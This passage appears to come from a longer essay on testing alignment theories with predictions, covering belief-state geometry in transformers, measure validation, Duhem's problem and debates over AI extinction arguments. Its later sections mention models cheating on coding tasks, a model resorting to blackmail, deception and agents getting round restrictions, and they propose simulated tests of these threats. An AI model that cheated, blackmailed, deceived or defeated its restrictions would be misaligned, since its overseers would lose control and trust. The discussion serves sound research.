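Computational mechanics began as a theory of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It answers a narrower question than shard theory, and much more definitely. Suppose a process with hidden states produces a stream of letters. To predict the letters as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of its belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated these probabilities for several processes and looked for them inside transformers trained only on the letters.

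Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. The calculation is easier to follow for a similar process with round numbers. At each step, this process stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then produces the letter that goes with its new state with probability 0.8, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.1.

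An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. After an A, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The process may then change state, so the observer updates the probabilities to 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies each probability by that state's chance of producing a B, which gives 0.066, 0.136 and 0.017. Dividing by their sum gives the new belief state, (0.30, 0.62, 0.08). Seeing B before A would have given (0.62, 0.30, 0.08), so the order of the letters matters.

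In general, let η be the row of current probabilities. For each letter *x*, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to state *j*. The new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. One letter can lead to three points, two letters to nine, and eight letters to up to 6,561. Each new letter squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. For Mess3, repeating this produces a fractal, a shape with copies of its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal without looking at a network.

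### Finding the triangle in a transformer

The theory determines what a perfect predictor has to know, but not how a network should store it. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear code, which is an auxiliary assumption. At each position in the text, their transformer had a list of 64 activations called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the best fit of the form

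b ≈ Wa + c

where *a* is the list of 64 activations after the last layer and *b* contains the three ideal probabilities. *W* has 192 entries and *c* has three. When they plotted the fitted points, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was off by about 0.02.

With 195 adjustable numbers, a regression might produce a fractal from almost any activations. To check this, the researchers shuffled the belief states so that each set of activations had the wrong target, while the targets as a whole still formed the same fractal. All the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent, and the error was similar on both. They then repeated the analysis at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the transformer got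 better at predicting letters, so the shape didn't come from the network's design alone.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the transformer represents only its forecast for the next letter. In the round-number process, if the probability of the first hidden state is *p*, the probability that the next letter is A is

0.17 + 0.49p

and the same formula holds for the other two letters and their states. The next-letter forecasts therefore form a smaller copy of the same triangle, with the same pattern inside. Mess3 has this property too, so the famous picture of the fractal can't distinguish belief states from next-letter forecasts, which the transformer has to produce anyway.

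In another process in the paper, different belief states can give the same prediction for the next bit. The process produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun with a 0. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it would be if the group had begun with a 1. Predicting only the next bit therefore doesn't require distinguishing the two cases, but the observer's belief states differ because the first bit will be needed to predict the third.

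This process has 36 belief states, and Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair in the transformer's representation. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in the measured distances, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-bit forecasts. This comparison is stronger evidence for the theory than the fractal.

They had to combine the activations from every layer to get this result, because no single layer contained the whole geometry. The theory allows that, since it doesn't specify a layer, but leaving the layer open also gave them more than one place to look. They could also have failed to find a linear representation, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

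### From three letters towards ordinary text

All these processes had between three and five hidden states. Ordinary text would need far more, and nobody can write down the process that produces it. Shai and colleagues also hadn't tested whether the transformer used the belief states they found.

Some of the difficulty with size may be manageable. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a follow-up in which several hidden processes shaped the data at once. The transformer kept a separate belief state for each process, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. For ten independent processes with three states each, separate belief states need only 20 dimensions in total, while a single belief state covering all 59,049 combined states would need 59,048.

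In 2025, researchers reported that pretrained language models could learn to predict hidden-state processes from a long prompt, without further training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six such models. One of the joint first authors was at MATS, and the mentors of its Simplex stream were co-authors. The team gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear regression on the best layer's activations explained between 83 and 99 percent of the variation in the ideal belief states. As the theory implies, the activations contained more information than the next-letter forecast for processes whose belief states do, and the regression found nothing extra for Mess3, whose belief states don't.

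Balcells and colleagues went beyond the 2024 experiments by changing the activations. When they overwrote the part that encoded the belief state with values for the correct belief, the models predicted about as well as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse. So the models seem to use the encoded belief state to make predictions.

The prompts were still very different from ordinary text. They were strings of the letters F, Q and V, and the researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well. Even then, the main model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found signs that the main model's activations contained better predictions than it made. The smallest model did worse, and on some processes it was no more accurate than a predictor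 that uses only the last letter.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drops the known process and searches language models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The corners of these shapes might stand for hidden states of ordinary language. The method worked on a toy model with a known answer. In the language models, only one group had support from both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

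At this point, computational mechanics has much the same problem that shard theory has always had. Without a known process, a researcher can predict that some features will form a triangle, but not which features, what the corners mean or how the points should fill the triangle. If the researcher searches enough groups of features, a few may look right by chance. Similarly, anyone who knows roughly what an agent was rewarded for can apply shard theory, but many different results will seem to fit it.

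A compromise is to control one part of a realistic setting. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* introduces a way to do this by generating natural-looking text around a hidden variable whose rules the researcher chooses. The researcher can then calculate the ideal beliefs about that variable without knowing the rest of the process behind the text.

Shard theorists could do something similar with rewards, and could have tried it on the 13 mouse networks. If a drive is most active in situations like those that brought reward, closeness to the corner should matter less to a mouse that found cheese over a wider area in training. The coefficients for the cheese's distance from the corner show no clear trend: −1.9 for the three-by-three region, −1.3 for five-by-five, −2.3 for thirteen-by-thirteen and −1.7 for fifteen-by-fifteen. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, and Mini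 and colleagues warn that the sizes of such coefficients are unreliable, so these results don't refute the idea. But a mentor could have asked the team to predict a trend before running the regressions.

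## What a failed or successful prediction shows

Suppose the maze team had predicted that the corner would matter less to mice trained with a larger cheese region, and then found no such trend. Shard theory might be wrong, or about 550 mazes might be too few to estimate the coefficients. The team couldn't tell which from the missing trend alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem early in the twentieth century in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Mentees will face it after almost any failed prediction about a network.

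### Which assumption failed?

One of Duhem's examples is about polarised light, which vibrates in a single direction. The physicist Neumann had made a claim about that direction, and another physicist, Wiener, worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam crossing its own reflection should form bright and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim was consistent with the result if brightness depended on potential energy instead.

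If a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply a result that doesn't happen, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. When the replication by McDougall's team failed, the fault could have been in the hypothesis or in the way the simulation mutated its networks.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. People who study networks can sometimes work like the watchmaker by building a network with a known structure and trying a measure on it before using that measure to test a theory.

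### How far a failure should lower confidence

Suppose a mentee assigns a probability of 0.5 to the theory being true and 0.6 to the measure being valid, meaning that it tracks the property the theory is about. Assume the two are independent. The predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if both hold and 0.2 otherwise. The mentee runs the experiment, and the predicted result does not occur.

| Theory | Measure | Probability before | Chance of a failure | Probability after |
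|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Valid | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| True | Invalid | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| False | Valid | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| False | Invalid | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The first two rows sum to about 0.32, the theory's new probability. Most of that comes from the second row, where the theory is true but the measure is bad.

If the mentee had first validated the measure, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.95, a true theory would have had only a 0.135 chance of failing the test. The same failure would then give

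P(theory | failure) = (0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

The failed prediction is 1.1 bits of evidence against the theory with the doubtful measure and 2.6 bits with the validated one. Validation makes less difference to a success, which would raise the theory's probability to 0.76 with the doubtful measure and 0.81 with the validated one.

Mentees should therefore validate the measure before they test the theory. After a prediction fails, they have a strong motive to find something wrong with the measure, and after one succeeds, they have a motive not to look. The formula itself doesn't require that order, since a mentee who checked the measure after the failure and became just as confident in it would also end up at 0.14.

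A few checks may be enough to give high confidence that a measure is valid. Suppose a valid measure would pass a check 95 percent of the time and an invalid one 30 percent of the time. Passing two such checks, if they are independent, raises the probability that the measure is valid from 60 percent to about 94 percent.

Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that calculations like these don't help decide what to blame. Two people who start with different opinions of the measure will draw different conclusions from the same failure, and they can't use the formula to find out who is right. Mayo thinks scientists often do solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. That leads to the same advice for mentees, because the only good way to get from 0.6 to 0.95 is to test the measure by itself.

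### Measuring something else by accident

Wentworth once worked as a data scientist at a startup that tested many changes to improve its sign-up pages. Some of the changes affected how many people clicked through, and the staff thought they were learning what users cared about. Then Wentworth found that slow servers mattered far more than anything else. Reordering two screens, for example, could put an extra screen before the slow one and hide some of the delay. Several of the biggest effects had come from changes in the delay, not from what was on the screens.

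*You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* reports that the large majority of its author's experiments did not measure what he thought they did. It makes the same claim about forecasts, saying that a prediction made completely precise usually isn't about the thing the person wanted to predict. This is a problem for a mentor who wants a mentee to replace "more modular" with a score and a threshold. The mentee needs the score, but also needs some reason to think that it measures modularity.

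An invalid measure can also produce the predicted result. The calculation above assumed that this would happen only 20 percent of the time. If an overlooked factor, like the startup's slow servers, made it happen 70 percent of the time, a success would raise the theory's probability to 0.67 instead of 0.76.

Wentworth adds that when people do understand an experiment well enough to know what it measures, they can usually predict the result and so learn nothing from it. If a pendulum gives the wrong answer in a physics class, the student will suspect the pendulum rather than the laws of physics. Wentworth concedes that such an experiment does show whether the apparatus works. A mentee needs this kind of experiment to check a measure, even though it is useless for testing a theory.

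His main remedy is to measure many things at once. He retells Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who tried to train rats to go to the third door from wherever they started. The rats kept going back to the door where the food had been. The experimenter painted the doors to look alike, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor to hide the lights, but the rats could still tell which door it was. They were going by the sound of the floor, and he had to put the corridor on sand to stop them. The experimenter found the problem by testing one assumption at a time, much as Mayo recommends.

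A reader objected that the more things you measure, the more of them will be correlated by chance. Zhou and Ackerman widened their confidence intervals for the same reason. A mentee can also avoid the problem by choosing one measure for the test in advance and using the others only to work out what happened.

Wentworth also expects new measuring instruments to matter more to science than most single experiments. Jenner's trial led to one vaccine, and almost a century passed before the next, but Pasteur's work with a microscope led to several in quick succession. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes an exercise in which mentees had to invent measuring tools for alignment. Rohan came up with little that he found interesting, and thought that more examples from the history of science would have helped. If Wentworth is right, a mentee who validates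 a measure has done something useful even if the theory then fails.

### Opposite verdicts on the same network

McDougall's team ran into this problem with modularity. One of their measures used the size of the weights between units, and another used derivatives, which show how much one unit's output changes when another's does. The two seemed to give very different results, and one could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none.

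It isn't hard to see how that could happen. Suppose a unit receives a signal *a* from another part of the network and outputs

max(0, 3a − 10)

If *a* never goes above 2, the unit never switches on. A measure based on weights will still show a strong connection, because the weight is 3. But the derivative is always zero, because changing *a* has no effect.

In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues reported that trained networks were typically easier than randomly initialised ones to divide into clusters with strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. According to Filan, when they reran the experiments with a different measure, they found no more modularity than expected by chance. A theorist who had predicted that training produces modules, but had not named a measure, could have called either result the real test.

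*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether clusters found from a network's weights have specialised roles by comparing them with random groups of units. It disabled each group to see what changed, and generated images showing what the group's units responded to. The clusters showed some signs of specialising. But making a network more clustered may not make it more specialised. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained networks to form clusters that interact as little as possible. These networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised by task.

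These two results are compatible, since the first compares groups within a network and the second compares different networks. They do mean that a theorist who predicts specialised parts has to test for specialisation rather than just count connections. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) similarly warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by functional modules. It also suggests comparing the clusters that different measures find. Two measures might both give a network a score of 0.4 but divide it in completely different ways, so matching scores don't show that the measures agree.

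A mentee could validate a modularity measure on a network with known modules, such as two separately trained digit readers connected to a small adder. The measure should score this network well above a copy with its weights shuffled. The mentee could then add units that connect strongly to both readers but are set to stay permanently off. The score should stay the same, since nothing new passes between the readers. A measure based only on weights would probably fail this second test.

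Passing these checks wouldn't guarantee that the measure works on modules a network has learned on its own. LLC estimates did well on linear networks with known answers, but Ji and colleagues found problems with the estimates in a language model.

### Does it matter when the prediction was made?

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how much a successful prediction supports a theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but shouldn't impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought that whether the theory or the data came first made no difference in itself. In his view, people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually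 have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory stronger.

Patrick Maher's example is probably the best argument on Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them, and adds that the next will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, also with heads last, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. Reciting the flips afterward only takes memory, but a guesser would get all 99 right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results.

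*Prediction and accommodation revisited* replies that Maher's example doesn't show that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically important way. On a related view, how much evidence supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used that evidence to build it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newtonian predictions, but Einstein didn't use that fact to construct general relativity, so it could still support his theory.

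Some philosophers go further and hold that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If you draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black, you might conclude that between 27 and 33 percent of the tickets are black. You built that hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well because you already had good reason to trust the model of random draws and only had to estimate one number.

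A theorist explaining a result about a network usually has much more freedom than that. Suppose there are eight reasonable combinations of measure and threshold, and if the theory is false, each has an independent 20 percent chance of appearing to confirm it. The chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

Even if a true theory were certain to produce at least one success, finding one would be less than 0.3 bits of evidence for the theory. Committing to one combination beforehand avoids this problem.

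So Mill and Keynes seem to be right that the date of a prediction doesn't by itself add to the evidence. But an outsider can't check how many combinations a mentee tried, or which facts the mentee had in mind when forming the theory. A dated prediction is a simple way to answer both questions.

### Revisions that predict something new

When a prediction fails, a theorist can nearly always save the theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science, thought this was often reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that a research programme has a hard core of central claims and a set of auxiliary assumptions that researchers adjust when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the old version nor any rival did, and some of those predictions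 come true. He called it degenerating if the new versions only explain away past failures, or if their new predictions keep failing.

Astronomers twice responded to a failed prediction of Newton's theory by keeping the theory and proposing an unseen planet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but it didn't exist. Both proposals were reasonable because each gave astronomers something new to look for.

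By this standard, McDougall's team responded well to its failed replication, because its new explanation led to the untested prediction about randomly drawn goals. Lakatos would have called the revision theoretically progressive, but not empirically progressive until somebody confirmed the prediction.

Narrowing a claim is another kind of revision, and Lakatos showed how it can go wrong. Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals two, but the formula fails for some solids with holes. A mathematician could exclude all solids with holes, but that would also exclude a cube with a square tunnel through it, for which the formula works (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). At worst, the claim becomes "the formula holds for every solid for which it holds". A mentee makes this mistake by claiming that changing goals make networks modular "if the goals change in the right way",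 and then judging which way was right by which networks became modular.

### Deciding what to do next

The mentor and mentee can work down this list after a failure.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The measure gets a known answer wrong, or two measures of the same property disagree | Repair the measure and leave the theory alone for now. |
| The measure and the auxiliary assumptions pass separate checks, but the prediction still fails | Revise the theory, then derive a new prediction from the revised version. |
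| The prediction fails only in systems that lack one of the theory's premises | Narrow the scope, and predict what will happen in new systems on both sides of the boundary. |
| Two revisions have explained old failures without a successful new prediction, or nobody can afford to test the assumptions separately | Stop, and write up what failed. |

The first row comes first because the other decisions depend on a working measure. It also applies after a successful prediction, when the mentor may have to insist on it. The last row would have suited the image-editor project, where any of many crude shortcuts could have caused the failure.

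The limit of two revisions is arbitrary. Lakatos wouldn't have set one, because he thought a degenerating programme could always recover. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Nobody could detect the shift until 1838, because earlier instruments weren't precise enough. A mentee with ten weeks may not be able to wait for a better measure, but can record which one wasn't good enough so that somebody with a better one can try again.

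## Whether the requirement pulls theory toward what can be tested now

In 1550, a teacher who accepted only predictions that students could check within ten weeks would have rejected the shift in the stars' apparent positions that Copernicus's theory implied. The teacher might have had them compare tables of planetary positions instead. The students would have finished on time, but they would have learned very little about whether the Earth moves, because the old and new theories predicted those positions about equally well.

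A mentor who asks for predictions about trained networks could distort alignment theory in the same way. Mentees might choose questions because they can answer them within a short programme, or reshape a framework to suit the models and measures available. They might also drop claims about much more capable systems because those claims imply nothing about today's systems. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence of how often they happen.

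### Questions that fit a short programme

Altair's fellows finished no papers in three months, while Altair thought that teams with an experimental project could often finish one in that time. A mentee who knows this and will soon apply for jobs has a good reason to prefer an experimental project, whatever the mentor asks for.

Time also limits what a mentor can pass on. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* points out that university students pick up scientific method from an adviser they meet regularly for years, while a MATS mentee has a few months. Its author wanted MATS to teach philosophy of science directly in seminars. A mentee who hasn't yet learned to judge which test matters will probably settle for one that is easy to run, though the letter doesn't draw this inference.

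A reply on behalf of MATS listed "forming testable hypotheses" among the skills the program tried to develop. It also listed exercises in breaking a problem down as if time and computing power were unlimited, which should draw theory away from what can be tested now. By 2026 MATS was describing the goal of its theory track as conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models. Its staff may have noticed theorists drifting towards experiments, but MATS doesn't give that as the reason.

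A study could measure the effect by comparing the questions mentees propose when they apply with the ones they are working on in the last week, in streams with and without the requirement, but nobody has published one. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, the team with the best-documented path, moved away from testing. After their replication failed, they published a list of experiments for other people to run and went to work on the definition of modularity.

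The open letter also contains an argument for the requirement. Its author doubted that analysing the insides of networks by hand was worth much unless researchers chose their experiments to test particular predictions of a theory. On that view, requiring a prediction keeps mentees from wasting time in a different way, by studying whatever part of a network happens to be accessible.

### Frameworks reshaped around the available tools

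Work on singular learning theory has drifted somewhat toward what can be tested now. The theory's central prediction is about when a learner switches from one solution to another, but later work on attention heads used the local learning coefficient mainly as a measuring tool. That work is useful, but its successes are not evidence for the original prediction. Similarly, researchers who looked for belief states in language models chose processes that the models could already predict well. That was sensible for a first attempt, but it leaves out the cases where the theory is most likely to fail.

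Changing a framework to suit real networks can also improve it. The theorem that capable agents contain world models assumed a level of performance that no agent in its own experiment reached. Theorists then proved versions for agents that only do well on average. A mentor can ask whether the revised framework still implies anything about the systems it was meant for. The new theorems do, since an agent that always does well also does well on average. A theory of modularity rewritten as a theory of the measure Q would not, because it would no longer cover a system whose modules Q can't detect.

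### Will findings about today's networks last?

At the end of 2024, Wentworth said he tended to worry more that findings about existing networks wouldn't carry over to future ones than that researchers would fail to get results on existing networks. His main example was the step from an ordinary chatbot to a much larger model that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. Findings about the chatbot might still be true of the larger model, but the relationship between the model's words and its effects on the world would be very different, so those findings might no longer answer the questions people cared about.

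Only some findings have held when the scale changed. Researchers found belief states in pretrained language models as well as in small transformers, but the usual method of estimating the local learning coefficient, which was accurate on linear networks, had problems in a language model. Wentworth described a change in both a system's size and what people use it for, and neither case tests that combination.

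He also thinks interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, are wrong to focus on language models, because he ultimately wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network represents. If a researcher finds a link between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model, that is a fact about how people write, and the researcher still has to work out how the writing relates to actual people and dogs. An image generator trained on photographs might link the part of a picture that shows a person to the part that shows a dog, which is much more direct evidence about where dogs tend to be when people are around.

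One researcher replied that the field isn't yet ready to ask such questions. It is still working out, for example, when networks become modular or how they correct errors in their activations, and the answers should be roughly the same for images and text. Wentworth agreed that the field was at that stage but largely blamed its choice to study language models.

Another objection was that images are messier to work with than text. A picture shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in one light, and somebody has to work out that it shows a chair before doing anything useful with it. With text, people have already done that work. Wentworth answered that getting from the pixels to the chair is one of the main things he wants to understand, and arguably the main one. Participants also disagreed about whether larger models are easier to interpret. One had heard that more techniques work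 on bigger and smarter language models, perhaps because their representations are more orderly, but another would have bet weakly that bigger models are harder to interpret.

Mentees should choose the kind of network that suits their claim, rather than picking a language model simply because the software for studying it already exists. If the claim is that changing goals produce modules, either a language model or an image network will do, and an effect that appeared only in image networks would show that the claim was too broad. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts that come from the world, so testing it on text requires an extra assumption about how words relate to things. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola draws on agreement between text and image networks, which suggests that this assumption is often, though not always, reasonable.

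### When theory runs ahead of practice

In 2022, Wentworth pointed out the opposite danger. His theory was progressing considerably faster than he had expected, while getting it to work in practice was going slightly slower. He noted that this can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, though the difference was still too small to worry him much. He had hoped to have efficient methods for calculating natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of that year. He and a colleague, Jeffery Andrade, had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, and it basically hadn't worked.

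Two years later, after the image-editor project had failed, a commenter reminded Wentworth of the warning. He replied that getting from theory to practice had been about as difficult as he expected. This is not very reassuring. If the warning sign is practice going slower than expected, a theorist who starts to expect less will no longer see it. A mentor who wanted to use the warning could instead choose a fixed standard, such as one successful prediction about some real system within a year.

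His two worries are compatible. A researcher can learn things about today's networks that soon become irrelevant, and can also prove theorems that never become relevant to any network. A test on a current network guards against the second problem but not the first.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

The most serious loss would be claims about systems far more capable than today's, since those are often what drew mentees to theory. There is especially little evidence about this, because people rarely publish the questions they decided not to study. Outside mentoring, people still make such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

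In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that if a theory of deep learning has no testable implications for earlier systems, nothing makes its predictions about later ones credible. This is much the same demand that a mentor might make of a mentee. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. They also complain that whenever new evidence seems to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two say that their theory was compatible with it all along. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

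Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from current AI, including models that cheat on coding tasks and one that resorted to blackmail. They think a theory of "alien drives" would predict this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and blackmail are very human. A critic of their essay then brought up a chatbot persona that was obsessed with spirals, which seems less human. The dispute can continue indefinitely because nobody decided beforehand which behaviours would count as alien.

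A better reply is that some dangers can't show up in weak systems. An AI that can't plan an elaborate deception won't carry one out, so its honesty is little evidence that an AI that can plan one will be honest. One commenter argued that if a person can already think of a deceptive strategy for an AI in training, that is reason enough to worry that a more capable AI will find it too. Another critic pointed out that if pessimists and optimists expect the same things from today's systems, observing those systems can't refute either view.

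How much friendly chatbots count against the pessimists depends on what the pessimists expected. Suppose the optimists' theory gave friendly chatbots a probability of 0.99. If the pessimists' theory gave them 0.9, their arrival is only

log₂(0.99 / 0.9) ≈ 0.14 bits

of evidence for the optimists. If the pessimists would have said 0.5 before any such chatbot existed, it is about one bit. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. A dated forecast from either side would have been much better evidence than anybody's memory of what they used to think.

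A theory that lacks this kind of support may still be true. In one example from these debates, people have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's theory of gravity would seem strange and untestable to them. But the example only works if they have no special equipment. In 1797 and 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls indoors. The force on each small ball was roughly a fifty-millionth of its weight. Newton's theory implies that this force exists even in a bunker. Before a mentee concludes that a theory implies nothing about today's networks, it's worth checking whether it implies a small effect.

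### When is it fair for a theory to imply nothing about today's AI?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This claim may be impossible to test now, and the paper takes no position on whether it is true. It breaks one argument for the claim into steps, and derives from each step a condition that a model must meet before anyone can use it to evaluate that step.

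Suppose someone argues that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model with a stationary Moon can't help settle the argument, even if it is accurate in every other way. Similarly, one step in the argument about extinction is that an agent with the wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. To evaluate this step, we need a model in which the agent can take almost anything apart, which rules out a video game with indestructible walls and furniture.

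A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated for anyone to analyse, and experimenting on a real system would mean building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the danger, if it exists, could be "invisible to current scientific methods". The theorist here has a good reason not to make a prediction about today's networks, because the conditions come from the argument itself and weren't added after a test failed.

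They also suggest it may be possible to split the question into separate problems and study each with a simpler model. The steps in the table below come from their argument, and the other columns show how a mentee might carry them out.

| Step in the argument | A test that is possible now | What the test leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value. | Leave one thing that matters out of an agent's reward, and see whether the agent sacrifices it. | Whether better ways of specifying goals would work |
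| An agent with the wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart. | Build a simulated world where everything contains useful material, and measure how much the agent dismantles. | Whether an agent trained in some other way would pursue its goal as hard |
| Taken to the extreme, this would kill everyone. | None | The whole step |
| A powerful agent will get round any restrictions. | Put the restriction inside the simulation, where the agent can interfere with it, and compare weaker and stronger agents. | Restrictions that no present agent could defeat |

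In 1998, two researchers got a result like the one in the first row when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues cited this result to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, because people in the field already knew about them. The commenter seems right. The bicycle result supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't favour Yudkowsky's theory over any other account on which badly chosen rewards cause trouble.

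The 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is a harder case. It argues that the classic worries are about systems that can plan and plot as people do, and that humans are the only known examples. On this view, if language models show no sign of plotting, then they aren't that kind of system, and their good behaviour is no reason to worry less about systems that are. The essay also argues that developers could safely make language models a thousand times larger if they kept the same training setup, but that such models would never make great scientific discoveries on their own, because the property that makes them safe also limits what they can do.

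The essay deserves credit for that last part, which is a prediction about real systems, but the prediction has become harder to defend. By 2026, agents built on language models were proposing and testing alignment methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas. A defender could reply that developers have changed the training since 2023, and the author did expect a "tiny tweak" to turn a safe design into a dangerous one someday. But the essay doesn't explain how to recognise the tweak, so a defender can dismiss any amount of good behaviour by saying that the well-behaved system falls outside the theory.

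Readers suggested several ways to make the theory easier to test. One thought that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, and that careful experiments on models deliberately given a suspected flaw could provide relevant evidence. The author conceded that a taste for clickbait may have influenced the title, but mostly stood by it. Another reader objected to dividing AI into two classes and asked how goal-directed a system must be to reach a given level of usefulness. It might have turned out, for example, that anything as useful as a language model had to be as goal-directed as a chimpanzee. A third reader noted that if humans are the model for dangerous AI, the theory should imply something about human thinking that researchers could check, perhaps with brain scans.

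A mentor could ask the mentee to name the premise that today's systems don't satisfy, and to describe an observation, short of a catastrophe, that would show that a later system satisfies it. If the mentee can do both, it's reasonable for the theory to imply nothing about current networks. But if the mentee names a different missing premise each time a more capable system behaves well, they are protecting the theory from refutation.

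### Ways to limit the pull

A mentor can keep the requirement and still leave room for theory by setting the following limits. No mentor has published them as a set of rules, so the argument for them relies on inference from how earlier projects went.

One way to reduce this pull is to wait until the mentee has a theoretical claim before requiring a prediction. A mentee who has to make a prediction about a network in the first week will probably start from whatever is easy to measure. Wentworth warned that other people can accidentally replace a half-formed idea just by suggesting solutions, and a convenient measure might replace it in the same way. The mentor could first ask which properties the theory assumes and which it derives, and ask about networks only once the mentee can answer.

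The mentor can also accept evidence from outside real machine learning systems. An experiment on Wentworth's bacteria would test whether natural selection produces consistent trade-offs, and his Existing Evidence exercise takes only an afternoon. Toy models are useful when the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. In each case the mentee should write down what connects the evidence to networks. For the bacteria, it is the assumption that gradient descent favours consistent trade-offs for similar reasons, which a sceptic could reasonably reject.

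With every test, the mentee should record which part of the theory it leaves untested, as in the last column of the table. This makes it harder for the mentee to treat a success with simulated agents as support for the whole argument about extinction, or for a critic to treat a failure as refuting it. If several mentees in a row leave the same step untested, the mentor can see from these records that the group is avoiding it.

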